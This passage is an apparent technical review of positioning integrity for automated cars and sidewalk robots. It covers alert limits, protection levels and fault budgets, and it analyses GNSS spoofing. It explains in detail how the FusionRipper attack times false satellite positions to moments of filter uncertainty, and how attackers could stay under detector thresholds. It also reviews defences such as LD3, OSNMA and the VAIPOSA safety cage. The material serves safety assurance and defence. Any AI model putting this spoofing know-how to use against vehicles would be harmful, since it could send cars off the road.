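| Vertical alert limit | 1.30 m | 1.40 m |
| Angular error in each direction | 1.5° | 0.5° |
| Lateral accuracy, 95% of the time | 0.20 m | 0.10 m |

The vertical error limit starts as a third of the 4.4-metre clearance between road decks, so that a car can be placed on the correct level of a stacked interchange. The lateral limit is larger for smaller cars. For a mid-size car, it is 0.72 metres on freeways and 0.44 metres on local streets.

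The slower road needs more accurate positioning almost entirely because its lane is narrower, which leaves 0.30 metres less room on each side of the car. Speed doesn't enter the geometry, and the paper applies the same failure rate to both roads. One could argue that the slower road should be allowed a higher failure rate, because a car drifting over a line at 20 miles per hour does less harm than one at 70. Reid and colleagues also describe their limits as worst cases, so a car with a detailed map could accept larger errors wherever the street is wide and straight.

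The limits are also optimistic because the rectangle assumes that the car drives down the middle of its lane. The budget gives planning and control their own shares of the failure probability but sets aside no distance for their errors. A car that steers 0.2 metres off centre on a freeway would leave its lane well before its position error reached 0.57 metres.

These limits are still much tighter than those in other transport. A fully automatic aircraft landing has a vertical limit of 5 metres, and identifying which of two parallel tracks a train is on has a limit of 2.5 metres.

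### Map errors and human supervision

The Ford limits apply to the car's position relative to its map, and the map may be wrong as well. Reid, Neish and Manning (2022), in *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles*, split the allowance between the two. They wrote the paper at Xona Space Systems, which develops navigation satellites and so has a commercial interest in strict positioning requirements. If the errors are independent, their squares add:

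σ²(total) = σ²(localisation) + σ²(map)

If the car and the map get equal shares of the error budget, each gets the total divided by √2, so the local-street limit of 0.29 metres becomes 0.21 metres each. This rule suits small random surveying errors, but not a kerb that builders moved by half a metre after the survey, because that error is the same on every trip and averaging won't remove it.

The 2022 paper covers driver assistance, in which a person must watch the road and take over if the system fails. Some of these functions need less precision. After the map's share of the error budget is subtracted, a car's lateral position error on a freeway must stay within 2.26 metres to identify the road, 1.11 metres to identify the lane and 0.41 metres to keep the car centred in that lane.

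Human supervision adds a factor to the crash equation, the probability that the driver misses the failure. Reid and colleagues set it at 40%, based on studies in which about 37% of takeovers failed. The allowed rate of localisation failures rises to 10⁻⁶ per hour, a hundred times the 2019 limit. Most of that increase comes from a more modest safety target, about 2.5 times better than today's roads instead of fifty. Supervision reduces the danger from system failures only by a factor of 2.5, even though it requires the driver's constant attention.

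### The four cases, and the dangerous one

While driving, the car doesn't know its true position, so it can't check its error against the alert limit. It has to calculate a bound on the error and check that instead. The method comes from aviation, and Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an article in the European Space Agency's navigation encyclopedia, sets out the usual terms. With *e* for the true error:

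- The alert limit (AL) is the largest error at which the position is still fit for the intended use.
- The time to alert (TTA) is the longest permitted delay between the error passing that tolerance and a warning.
- The protection level (PL) is a bound that the system computes so that P(|e| > PL) is no greater than the required integrity risk.
- The integrity risk is the probability that |e| > AL while the system declares its position usable and gives no effective warning within the TTA.

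Navipedia leaves the warning out of its basic definition of integrity risk for simplicity, but says that many users include it. A safety case needs to include the warning, because an error that triggers a timely stop is a different event from one that doesn't. Saleh and colleagues list an alert limit of 0.4 metres and a time to alert of one second for locating vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 13 metres in that second.

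If errors follow a normal distribution, the protection level is a multiple of the stated uncertainty:

PL = K × σ

The required risk determines K, as Inside GNSS's *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes* explains. For a risk of 10⁻⁸, K is 5.73. A freeway car with a stated uncertainty of 8 centimetres then has a protection level of 0.46 metres, below its 0.57-metre limit, so it can keep relying on its position. At 12 centimetres, the protection level is 0.69 metres, which exceeds the limit, and the car has to stop relying on that position. A monitor can repeat this comparison throughout a trip.

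Four outcomes are possible, shown here with example figures for the freeway limit of 0.57 metres:

| Case | True error | Protection level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 m | 0.40 m | The car continues, and is right to |
| Misleading | 0.50 m | 0.40 m | The bound has failed, but the error is still tolerable |
| Hazardously misleading | 0.80 m | 0.40 m | The car continues and may be outside its lane |
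| Unavailable | 0.80 m | 0.90 m | The car recognises that it can't rely on its position |

The hazardously misleading case is the dangerous one. The car behaves the same way in the first three rows because it has only the protection level to go on, which is 0.40 metres in each. Engineers can tell the rows apart only by later comparing logged positions with a better reference. Misleading cases are especially useful in these tests because they show that the bound is too small before anyone gets hurt.

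The unavailable row has the same 0.80-metre error as the dangerous one, but there the car can respond.

### Adding up the faults

Because driving can't demonstrate a risk of 10⁻⁸, developers calculate it. They list the ways the system could fail, including the case where nothing is broken and ordinary noise happens to be large, and add up the contributions:

integrity risk = Σᵢ P(Fᵢ) × P(hazardous error | Fᵢ)

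Here Fᵢ is a fault hypothesis, P(Fᵢ) is its probability, and the last term is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a warning when that fault is present. A common fault is tolerable if the system nearly always catches it, but a fault that the system never catches has to be extremely rare.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *IM-GIV*, did this for a system that combines satellites, inertial sensors and a camera. Each of the three either has a fault or doesn't, which gives eight hypotheses. The researchers assumed fault probabilities of 10⁻⁵ for a satellite measurement, 10⁻³ for an inertial one and 10⁻⁴ for a camera one, and allowed a total integrity risk of 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the faults are independent, the probability of a satellite fault and a camera fault coinciding is 10⁻⁹. Even if that combination always caused a hazardous error, it would use only 1% of the allowance,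 so the team left it out. They divided the horizontal half of the allowance equally among the remaining six hypotheses.

In field experiments, the computed bound followed the true error under the different fault modes, and the position stayed available throughout all six. That availability figure applies after the system has correctly and promptly excluded the faulty measurement, which is hard to do beside a glass tower. The team also assumed the fault probabilities, based on hardware quality. But a receiver in good working order can still pick up a reflected signal, and on some streets that happens far more often than once in 100,000 measurements.

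The calculation leaves out the double fault on the assumption that satellite and camera faults are independent, but they aren't if the camera search starts from the satellite position. If one satellite fault in ten also misled the camera, the double fault would have a probability of 10⁻⁶, a thousand times higher than the calculation assumed and ten times the whole allowance. The calculation also can't cover spoofing, which has no fixed probability.

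Independence matters just as much when a vehicle pairs satellite positioning with map matching by camera, radar or lidar, a design that Reid, Neish and Manning describe as common in the industry. The two methods complement each other because tall buildings block satellite signals but give a lidar plenty to match, while an open rural highway has a clear view of the sky but few landmarks. ISO 26262 lets developers meet its strictest grade with two independent systems of a lower grade.

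### A limit for a sidewalk robot

The same method works for a delivery robot, although nobody has published road standards or crash statistics to put into it. All the robot figures below are illustrative.

Suppose the footway is 1.5 metres wide and the robot 0.6. In the middle of the footway it has 0.45 metres on each side. Unlike the Ford calculation, this one should subtract steering error, since a robot that weaves around pedestrians is rarely in the middle. With 0.15 metres for steering:

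alert limit = (1.5 − 0.6)/2 − 0.15 = 0.30 metres

The limit on position error depends heavily on the width of the footway. When the footway is 1.2 metres wide, the limit falls to 0.15 metres. A row of rubbish bins could narrow a footway to that width on collection day, and the map wouldn't show it.

Satellite positioning won't come close to 0.30-metre accuracy in a city. In the San Francisco experiment by Dubiner and colleagues, the median error across the street was still about ten times that after fusion. The robot can avoid most of the problem by measuring its distance to the kerb with a camera. The alert limit then applies to that measurement, so errors in the satellite position and the map no longer matter. At a ramp, where the robot may need its map again, giving the map an equal share of the error budget would reduce the robot's own limit to 0.21 metres.

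The limit varies over the trip. The robot needs a position error below 2.5 metres to choose between two crossings that start five metres apart at the same corner. A safety case should therefore state an alert limit for each manoeuvre, because a single limit would be needlessly strict for some manoeuvres or unsafe for others.

The frequency limit makes more sense per crossing than per hour, since the danger is concentrated at crossings. Suppose the operator accepts one serious collision in 100 million crossings, and one wrong entry into the road in 20 ends in such a collision. The limit for wrong entries is then one in five million crossings. If half of that is allotted to localisation, its integrity risk is 10⁻⁷ per crossing. At that rate, a fleet of 2,000 robots each making 40 crossings a day would make about 29 million crossings a year, with roughly three wrong entries expected from localisation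 errors.

At a rate of 10⁻⁷, K is 5.32, so a 0.30-metre limit requires a stated uncertainty below 6 centimetres. A fleet of this size could gather enough crossings to support that rate in about a year, if it had no failures and someone could verify the robot's true position at each crossing. Verifying 30 million positions would be a serious undertaking, but it is far more achievable than three billion miles.

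The one-in-20 figure is the weakest part of the calculation. Reid and colleagues took their ratio of fatal crashes from decades of road records, but no similar records exist for robots. The car ratio can't be used instead, because the outcome of a wrong entry depends on the traffic the robot meets, which differs greatly between a quiet lane and a four-lane road. If half of all wrong entries ended in a serious collision, rather than one in 20, localisation would have to be ten times more reliable.

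Robotics researchers already use the aviation measure. *Toward Certifying Maps for Safe Registration-based Localization Under Adverse Conditions* (2023) describes earlier projects that calculated the risk of hazardously misleading information for robots navigating by landmarks. One project used the results to decide where to add landmarks. A delivery company could similarly put a distinctive marker at a crossing where its cameras have little to match, if the city allowed it.

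### Whether the stated uncertainty deserves belief

The protection level is only as reliable as the stated uncertainty, σ. If the true typical error is twice σ, a bound at 5.73σ is only 2.87 true standard deviations out, and the error exceeds it about once in 240 cases instead of once in 100 million. If the true typical error is four times σ, the error exceeds the bound about 15% of the time. Mismatches of this size are realistic, since the filter that located Wi-Fi devices in *Towards Networked One Search Agent Systems* had errors four to five times its stated uncertainty.

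*Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that tend to be confused. Integrity is about whether the risk of using a dangerously wrong position without warning is low enough for a particular operation. Credibility is about whether the evidence and model behind a stated uncertainty justify it. An integrity calculation needs credible inputs, but those inputs may show that the machine should stop.

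The paper illustrates the difference with three hypothetical scenarios. In the first, the error grows, but the system raises its stated uncertainty to match and withdraws the position in time. Accuracy is poor, but the report is credible and nobody relies on a bad position. In the second, the error happens to be small, but the stated uncertainty is too low because the designers ignored a dependence between two sensors. The claim is unsound even though nothing has gone wrong yet. In the third, the system gives no warning of a dangerous error. That calls for an investigation, but it doesn't by itself prove that the risk exceeds the requirement, since even a system that meets its target will fail occasionally.

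That last point is correct, but an operator could abuse it by blaming every failure on residual risk. At 10⁻⁸ per hour, a fleet with a million hours of operation has a 1% chance of at least one such failure, so seeing one would be strong grounds for doubting the calculation.

Engineers need far less data to check credibility than to check integrity. Where they have a reference position, they divide each error by its stated uncertainty, square the result and take the average. For an unbiased estimate in one dimension, the average should be close to 1. If errors are typically twice the stated uncertainty, it will be about 4, and engineers can detect that with a few hundred independent measurements. The test is less informative about very rare errors. Suppose a receiver is accurate except for one fix in 10,000 that is 5 metres off. A few hundred measurements will probably contain no bad fix,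 yet the receiver exceeds the freeway limit 10,000 times as often as the permitted rate of one in 100 million.

Using larger uncertainties to be safe raises the protection level, which makes the position unavailable more often. Tian and colleagues mention an earlier method whose protection levels reached tens of metres. Such a bound may well contain the true error, but no car could drive with it under a limit of 0.57 metres.

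### Gaps other than accuracy

In *ADAS Technology and PNT*, Säger, Mänz and Halft (2026) reviewed 49 uses of positioning in automated machines, including delivery robots and robotaxis, and analysed the 24 that had not yet reached full technical maturity. They identified the main gaps as availability, robustness and verification, "not accuracy alone". Availability here means having a usable position throughout the operating area, and robustness includes withstanding jamming and spoofing. The European Space Agency funded the study (NAVISP EL1-115 bis), and the consultancy acitoflux presented it in July 2026.

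The consultants scored each use on ten dimensions, where a score below 0.5 means no real gap and one above 2.5 means the gap blocks the use. Economic deployment, which covers cost, scale and verification, had the largest average gap, at 1.86, compared with 1.57 for technical performance. Both averages fall in the band for strong constraints, so the study doesn't show that the technical problems are solved. The scores are the consultants' judgements, based on interviews and published material, and the agency commissioned the work to find projects to fund. The scores are better evidence of what the industry finds difficult than of how often positioning fails.

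KENOTOM's *ADAS Technology and PNT* (2026), a parallel study for the same programme, reached a similar view in September and added continuity and delay to the requirements. It also notes that a highly automated vehicle uses its position to tell whether it is inside its approved operating area and when it has to fall back.

Säger and colleagues propose pooling signal-quality readings from vehicle fleets to map where reception repeatedly fails. A robot operator could use such a map to compare the expected protection level at each crossing with the alert limit there, and avoid crossings where the position would seldom be usable.

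## Deceiving a fused position estimate: the FusionRipper experiment

Spoofing has no fixed probability to put into an integrity calculation, so developers have often relied on a design argument instead. They argue that a false satellite position can't control the fused estimate because the vehicle also carries lidar and inertial sensors. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested that argument in *Drift with Devil*, using an attack they named FusionRipper. They found that fusion weakens the effect of most false positions, but at certain moments a false position can take over the whole estimate.

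Their main target was the localisation software in Apollo, the driving system that the Chinese company Baidu uses for its robotaxis. The software uses a Kalman filter to combine a satellite position once a second, a lidar map match five times a second and inertial readings 200 times a second. Apollo's reported position error was 5.4 centimetres, the lowest among 18 recent fusion papers the team surveyed from leading robotics conferences. Fourteen of those papers also used some form of Kalman filter, so Apollo's design was typical.

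### How a false reading gains weight

When a sensor reading arrives, a Kalman filter moves its running estimate part of the way towards it. The fraction it moves, called the gain, depends on the filter's own uncertainty, σ(filter), and the reading's stated uncertainty, σ(reading):

K = σ(filter)² / (σ(filter)² + σ(reading)²)

The less certain the filter is, the closer K comes to 1 and the further the estimate moves towards the reading.

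The gate, which rejects implausible readings, depends on the same two uncertainties. A common version rejects a reading if

(reading − estimate)² > 3.84 × (σ(filter)² + σ(reading)²)

When the filter's estimate is more uncertain, the gate therefore accepts a larger offset in a false satellite position, and the gain gives that offset more weight. The figures below are invented to show the size of the effect. The satellite receiver's reported uncertainty is 0.10 metres in both columns, and the calculation leaves out the uncertainty that the vehicle's movement adds.

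| | Settled moment | Uncertain moment |
|---|---|---|
| Filter's uncertainty before the false reading | 0.05 m | 0.30 m |
| Lidar's stated uncertainty | 0.05 m | 0.50 m |
| Largest false offset that passes the gate | 0.22 m | 0.62 m |
| Gain | 20% | 90% |
| Position error after one false reading | 0.04 m | 0.56 m |
| Position error after five correct lidar readings | 0.01 m | 0.47 m |

When the filter is settled, lidar removes most of the error before the next satellite position arrives. When the filter is uncertain, the false position also reduces its uncertainty from 0.30 metres to about 0.09. The correct lidar readings that follow then have little weight, so each false position can add to the error left by the last. Once the error passes about one metre, the gate starts to reject correct lidar readings because they are too far from the estimate.

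Shen and colleagues observed this in Apollo and called it the take-over effect. They searched for the most damaging sequence of false positions in each ten-second stretch of a recorded drive in Sunnyvale, California. In 76% of the stretches, even the worst sequence moved the estimate by less than the 0.9 metres needed to put a car off a local road. In 14%, it moved the estimate by more than 2 metres, and the error grew exponentially. On an artificial drive with no sensor noise, the largest error was under 8 centimetres.

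The vulnerable stretches differed from the rest mainly in having high filter uncertainty at the start and high stated uncertainty from the lidar, with odds ratios of about 21 and 12 respectively (Fisher's exact test). Correlations were more moderate, at 0.42 and 0.44, and all these figures come from a single four-minute drive. But the gain formula predicts both effects, and the researchers confirmed their direction by changing the uncertainties one at a time.

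### Results on recorded drives

The full experiment used six recordings: the Sunnyvale drive and five drives from KAIST Complex Urban, a South Korean research dataset. Three of the five were on local roads and two were on highways. The researchers chose the three local drives, out of 18 candidates, on which Apollo's filter had the lowest position uncertainty. The dataset had no lidar map that Apollo could use, so they supplied a lidar position that was always correct and gave it a typical uncertainty. Using low-uncertainty drives and a perfect lidar position should both have made the attack harder.

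The attacker in the study knows the vehicle's true position and can set the position the receiver reports. The attacker can't see the filter's uncertainty, but can infer a vulnerable moment from how the vehicle moves. An attempt counted as a success if the fused position moved sideways far enough to take the car off the road or into oncoming traffic.

| | Off the road | Into the opposite lane |
|---|---|---|
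| Sideways error needed, local road | 0.90 m | 2.41 m |
| Sideways error needed, highway | 1.95 m | 2.86 m |
| Lowest success rate on any drive, given two minutes | 97% | 91% |
| Average success rate, given two minutes | 98.6% | 95.9% |
| Success rate with settings tuned on other drives | 84.2% | 80.7% |

The attack took about half a minute on average. The rates of 91% and above are best cases for the attacker, because the researchers tried many versions of the attack on each drive and reported the most successful one. The last row is a fairer estimate for an attacker who has to choose a version in advance.

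In the Korean results, the fused position went wrong even though the ideal lidar always gave the correct position. A better lidar therefore won't necessarily solve the problem if the filter gives its readings too little weight or rejects them.

Shen and colleagues also attacked two fusion programs designed for general robotics and succeeded every time. These results add little evidence, because both programs had errors of more than a metre without any attack, and attacks using random false positions succeeded almost as often.

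The researchers edited the satellite positions in the recordings and replayed them through the software, so none of these tests transmitted a false signal or put a real car at risk. The basic version assumed that the car would move as far as the position error but in the opposite direction, because Apollo steers continuously to keep its estimated position in the centre of the lane. The team checked this assumption by running Apollo's steering software with the Sunnyvale recording. The attack's success rates fell only slightly, from 98% to 97% for leaving the road and from 97% to 93.9% for entering the opposite lane. In a driving simulator with all of Apollo's functions switched on, the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. Apollo's obstacle detection was working, but the system relied on localisation alone to determine whether the car was leaving its lane.

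The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't determine whether Waymo's or General Motors' vehicles had the same weakness, because Apollo was the only production-grade system available to them. They also acknowledge that they didn't test fusion methods other than Kalman filters or show on a real road that an attacker could track a vehicle accurately enough. The results show a flaw in a common design, but not how likely an attack on a particular robotaxi would be to succeed in 2026.

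### Why a random failure rate misleads

The most useful comparison for a safety case is between FusionRipper and random errors. On the Sunnyvale drive, the researchers also fed Apollo false positions with random offsets of up to 10 metres. These took the car off the road in 3.7% of attempts and into the opposite lane in 0.2%, compared with 98% and 97% for FusionRipper. An engineer who tested the software with random satellite faults would correctly conclude that fusion rejects nearly all of them, but that conclusion wouldn't apply to spoofing.

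Being able to wait greatly improves an attacker's chances. About 24% of the ten-second stretches in Sunnyvale were vulnerable enough for the car to be taken off the road, so even the worst possible fault, occurring at random, has about a 24% chance of landing in one. An attacker who can wait two minutes gets twelve stretches. If they were independent, the chance of at least one vulnerable stretch would be 1 − 0.76¹², or 96%. Neighbouring stretches aren't independent, but the measured 98% suggests that the estimate is about right.

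A fault tree can miss this weakness if it assumes that a dangerous error requires false satellite and lidar positions at the same time, and so multiplies two small probabilities. FusionRipper requires only a false satellite position. The lidar has no fault, and its stated uncertainty may be accurate, but that uncertainty is temporarily high. Even if the three sensors measure position independently, the safety claim depends on how much weight each one has, and the satellite receiver's weight rises whenever the others become less certain.

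The moments of uncertainty also depend on how the vehicle is moving. *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) compared fast cruising on a straight road with pulling away from a standstill and accelerating through a turn. A delivery robot probably has vulnerable moments too, such as when its camera faces a blank wall and the satellite position becomes its best source.

### What a safety case can claim instead

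Instead of estimating how often attacks happen, the safety case can assume that one is under way and limit the harm. For a robotaxi, the claim might look like this:

- Attacker: can set the receiver's position and stated uncertainty for two minutes, knows how the software works, and can't alter the cameras, lidar or wheel sensors.
- Claim: from any starting moment on an approved street, the car's sideways error stays below 0.5 metres until it has stopped.
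- Evidence: a search for the most damaging false positions at every moment of a large set of recorded drives, including drives in fog and on streets with outdated maps.
- Defeater: one moment in any recording at which the error exceeds 0.5 metres.

The evidence has to include the result at the worst moment, because averaging over many drives would treat the attack as a random fault. The bound also holds only for the attacker described, so it doesn't cover, for example, one who can deceive the lidar at the same time. This approach is compatible with the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, under which engineers rate how feasible an attack is instead of assigning it a failure rate.

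A developer could make the bound easier to defend by limiting the gain for satellite readings. With a 20% limit, the false reading at the uncertain moment in the example would move the estimate by 0.12 metres instead of 0.56. The effects of repeated false readings could still accumulate, so the limit mainly gives a detector more time to catch them. The limit can also make the car less safe, because a car that has lost its lidar match in heavy rain may need a genuine satellite position to correct its estimate quickly.

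### Checking satellite positions against motion

The difference between a reading and the filter's prediction is called the innovation. Monitoring it is the easiest defence to add because the filter already calculates it. Apollo's gate is the simplest version of this check, and FusionRipper defeated it. A more sensitive version adds up small disagreements over time. *Resilience and Validation of GNSS PNT Solutions* (Humphreys, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the final report of a project under the American research centre CARMEN, describes an earlier detector of this kind that took 15 seconds to detect a drift of 5 metres per second. By then the position would be 75 metres off. Another, which used cheap inertial sensors, took three minutes.

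A vehicle can also predict its movement from its steering and speed, then compare the prediction with the satellite position. The CARMEN researchers tested SAVIOR, a detector of this type that works well on drones, on road traffic data and found it only slightly better than guessing. Errors that matter for drones can be as large as 50 metres, while half a metre is enough to take a car out of a narrow lane. On one winding drive, SAVIOR's model of the car's movement was wrong by more than a metre after one second.

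The project's own motion check is much finer. A satellite signal is a wave, and a good receiver can track its phase with millimetre precision. When a car hits a bump, its antenna rises by a few centimetres, which changes both the inertial sensor's readings and the phase of a genuine signal. An attacker can't easily predict the bumps, so the phase of a false signal won't match them.

Humphreys and colleagues tested this on recorded drives in Austin, Texas, by altering the satellite measurements as a car pulled away from a traffic light. The subtlest of three attacks produced an error of only half a metre in ten seconds. The detector caught all three within two seconds, with either an industrial inertial sensor or a cheap consumer one.

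Those results are for streets with moderately tall buildings. The researchers set the alarm threshold at the highest value from normal driving, which guarantees zero false alarms on the drives they used. Among the tallest buildings, reflections raised that value so much that the alarm would have missed the most subtle attack with the industrial sensor, and all but the most obvious attack with the consumer sensor. The method is therefore weakest on the streets where natural position errors are worst. It also needs a tightly integrated satellite and inertial system that commercial passenger cars didn't have when the report came out.

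### Checking the fused position against lane lines

A camera that detects lane lines can measure how far a car is from the centre of its lane without knowing where the lane is on a map. In 2020, Shen and colleagues suggested using this measurement as an independent check, and the CARMEN report tests a complete design called LD3. Qi Alfred Chen, one of the attack's creators, also led work on the defence.

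LD3 compares two distances from the lane centre, one from the fused position and the map, the other from the camera. It keeps a running total of their disagreement:

S(now) = max(0, S(before) + |disagreement| − 0.6 metres)

The alarm sounds when the total exceeds 0.1 metres. A disagreement of 0.5 metres never adds to the total, but one of 0.65 metres adds 0.05 metres at each check, so the alarm sounds on the third consecutive check.

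The team launched FusionRipper at 562 starting points in four recorded Korean drives. LD3 detected every attack and raised no false alarms in normal driving, and the average error at detection was below half a metre on every drive. No attack moved the car over a lane line before detection. But because the starting points came from only four drives, they amount to far fewer than 562 independent tests, and the researchers chose the alarm settings with knowledge of those drives.

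They also recorded a 25-kilometre drive at night and applied one aggressive attack to 98 segments of it, again with perfect results. But zero false alarms in 98 normal segments is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 3% per segment. Each segment was roughly a quarter of a kilometre long, so that rate could mean a false emergency stop about every eight kilometres. A fleet operator would need a far larger test before switching the system on.

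Detection alone didn't keep the car in its lane. When the car braked but kept steering by the false position, more than 75% of the attacks on one highway drive still succeeded. LD3 therefore combines the camera and the fused position while the car brakes, and gives less weight to whichever indicates the larger departure from the lane. With LD3, the car stopped inside its lane in every case, although four highway attacks briefly pushed it over the line. The team repeated the test with a car-sized vehicle in a parking lot at up to 4 metres per second. The largest error was 0.36 metres with LD3, and without it the car drifted 2.59 metres before someone pressed the emergency button. The parking-lot test covered the steering and braking but not the camera's lane detection, because the researchers took the lane position from the map.

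A safety case could reuse one of the project's smaller experiments almost unchanged. The camera check would be less independent than it appeared if the lidar also relied on lane paint to find its position. To test this, the researchers reran the map matching on recorded lidar scans, first with the lane markings erased and then with them moved sideways by half a lane. Apollo's average error stayed between 6.3 and 6.5 centimetres throughout. This is direct evidence of independence, whereas many arguments rely only on the two sensors using different hardware.

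LD3 switches off at intersections, where lane lines disappear. Humphreys and colleagues report that only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts succeeded there, because the attacker couldn't choose where the filter would become uncertain. A sidewalk robot has no lane lines, and the nearest equivalent, the kerb, disappears at ramps.

### Authenticating the signal

Galileo, the European satellite system, now offers a service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Satellites add cryptographic codes to the navigation data they broadcast, and receivers use public keys to verify that the data came from Galileo and that nobody changed it. According to *From Testing to Operations*, a report from the EU's space agency, EUSPA, the service became operational on 24 July 2025 and is mandatory in the newest tachographs, which record lorry drivers' working hours.

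Inside GNSS reported that the emphasis moved in early 2026 from building Galileo's OSNMA service to getting manufacturers to use it. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* describes the service's arrival in mass-market devices such as wearables and asset trackers, and lists autonomous driving as an emerging possibility. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most driverless vehicles already on the road can't use OSNMA because their receivers are too old to process the codes.

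OSNMA makes it much harder to invent a Galileo signal, but it doesn't prove that the position is right. A genuine message that arrives late still carries a valid code but gives the receiver a wrong distance. Shen and colleagues noted in 2020 that authenticated signals would therefore remain open to replay. EUSPA's *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide* states that OSNMA "does not prevent spoofing or jamming". The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* reports that a second Galileo service, which will authenticate the signal itself as well as the message, is still being qualified.

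In a safety case, OSNMA supports the claim that an attacker must do more than invent navigation data to produce a false position. The evidence should show what the receiver does with GPS signals it can't authenticate, and what happens when authentication fails. A receiver that returns to unauthenticated signals without warning after a failure offers little protection. Authentication also doesn't prevent position errors caused by a genuine signal bouncing off a glass tower.

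### The 2026 detectors for gradual spoofing

Recent detectors use machine learning to find patterns that a fixed threshold would miss. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, compare how far a car has moved according to its satellite receiver with how far it has moved according to its onboard sensors. Their neural network takes in the size of the mismatch, how fast it is changing and whether that change is speeding up. They trained it on part of AV-GPS, a public set of real drives with and without spoofing, and tested it on three others.

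| Test data | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Unused drives from the main set | 0.9% | 4.3% |
| A different location, partly under trees | 12.6% | 0.06% |
| One short drive with two attacks | 3.2% | 2.7% |

These rates are per decision, and a detector makes many decisions on each trip. If it made one a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.9% would produce about 31 false alarms an hour, and 12.6% would produce about 450. Many would come in clusters, so the car would stop fewer than 450 times, but it could hardly complete a trip under trees. Four standard neural networks the researchers tested for comparison had false-alarm rates of 9% to 13% at the new location. A developer would have to test such a detector on every kind of street in the operational design domain.

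On the short drive, the network detected one attack after four readings and the other after three. Sabir and colleagues acknowledge that two attacks are only an illustration. The high detection rates in the table are more encouraging, but they are calculated over individual moments during an attack and don't show the position error when the alarm is raised. A safety case needs that error in metres, because a prompt alarm and a late one can produce the same detection rate.

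Aldeen and colleagues instead use a vision-language model, an AI model that processes images and text together. The model uses four seconds of camera images, along with readings of speed, acceleration and turning, to classify the car as going straight, stopped, turning left or turning right. An alarm sounds if the satellite positions don't match. The researchers trained the model on video from Tokyo and tested it on their own drives in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, editing the recorded satellite positions to simulate attacks. It caught every false turn and every case in which the edited positions showed a stationary car moving. When they showed a moving car standing still, the model was right 88% to 93% of the time.

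This could help a vehicle notice that it is on the wrong street, but it wouldn't catch FusionRipper, because a car that drifts half a metre sideways is still going straight by both measures. Aldeen and colleagues explicitly exclude such drift attacks.

### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who has read about a detector can try to stay just below its threshold. Sabir and colleagues report no test of this kind, and Aldeen and colleagues exclude attacks that keep the camera, motion sensors and satellite positions consistent. The Austin experiment used deliberately subtle attacks with no tell-tale flaws in the signals, but it assumed that an attacker can't reproduce the effect of bumps in the road. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2026) simulates adversaries who limit their false positions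 to avoid detection, but these are dishonest robots misleading a fleet's dispatcher, not outsiders deceiving a robot. In that study, small falsifications were hard to detect from position data alone, and tracking whether each robot completed its pickups helped.

LD3 has had the most direct test. Humphreys and colleagues calculated how far an attacker could push the car without setting off the alarm, assuming complete knowledge of the detector and precise control of the fused position. The limit was 0.7 metres if the lane camera made no errors. If the attacker struck when the camera's error helped, the limit rose to 0.82 to 0.99 metres for an average error and 1.06 to 1.29 metres for a rare, large one. The researchers also applied the average effect of 40 recorded attacks on lane detection to the camera's side of LD3, which produced an average maximum error of only 0.08 metres. They didn't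 test an attack on the camera and the satellite receiver together.

A safety case needs this kind of bound, but this one is too loose for narrow streets. The limit for a large camera error on local drives was 1.06 to 1.14 metres. That is less than the 1.3 metres needed to leave the local roads in the report's recordings, but more than the 0.9 metres that was enough on the narrower local roads in the original FusionRipper study.

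Humphreys and colleagues put the probability of such a large camera error at 0.3% and consider it unrealistic that an attacker would know where one will occur. But camera errors may recur at the same place every day, such as where the lane paint has worn away, and an attacker could learn the location by riding in the same model of car. In that case, the 0.3% is another random failure rate applied to an attacker who can choose when to act. Lowering the alarm threshold would tighten the bound, but normal disagreements already reach almost 0.6 metres, so false alarms would stop the car. Until lane detection improves, a developer who relies on this check would have to keep the car off streets where an error of about a metre is dangerous.

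## A supervisor that weighs two position sources: the VAIPOSA safety cage

FusionRipper succeeded when the fusion filter gave a false satellite position too much weight. A supervisor could counter this by checking each position source before fusion and blocking or down-weighting any it finds unreliable. The European Space Agency (ESA) funded one such design, VAIPOSA. FBK, an Italian research institute, led the project from September 2024 to March 2026 with the navigation company GMV UK. Gomez, Griggio and colleagues explain how it works and report tests in a driving simulator in *A Safety Cage for Reliable GNSS and AI-based PNT*. SafeComp's *Program at-a-Glance* (2026) lists their paper for 23 September in València.

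A safety cage is a layer of simple rules around a component that engineers can't fully verify, such as a neural network. The older Simplex architecture similarly pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simpler, verified one that can take over. VAIPOSA has no such verified fallback. Either of its position sources can fail, so the cage has to select which one to use.

### Two estimates and a supervisor

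The satellite engine is a commercial program that computes an absolute position once a second. It also reports a horizontal protection level, with a permitted risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹.

The camera engine uses visual SLAM. Five times a second, it takes a pair of images from two forward-facing cameras and calculates how far the car has moved and turned since the previous pair. Neural networks pick out distinctive points in the images and match them. The engine has no stored map, so its estimate drifts. But the estimate doesn't start from a satellite position, so a false satellite position can't affect it.

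The cage reads both engines' outputs and quality figures, along with the camera images, and gives each engine a weight between 0 and 1. A Kalman filter then combines the weighted outputs. If both weights fall to zero, the cage sends a critical alarm to the vehicle's controller. The design doesn't cover what the vehicle does next, so a safety case would need a separate claim about that response.

The filter has no inertial or wheel sensor and infers speed and acceleration from the two positioning engines. When both fail, it can only extrapolate by assuming that the car keeps accelerating and turning as before.

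### From a list of faults to cut-offs

Gomez and colleagues began by listing what could go wrong with each engine, but they did not include deliberate spoofing. The satellite engine's list covers unintentional radio interference, antenna faults, and problems with the satellites, such as bad orbit data or poor geometry. The camera engine's list covers scenes with too little texture (a blank wall, fog or a dark tunnel), poor light, and hardware faults such as a stuck image or a dead camera.

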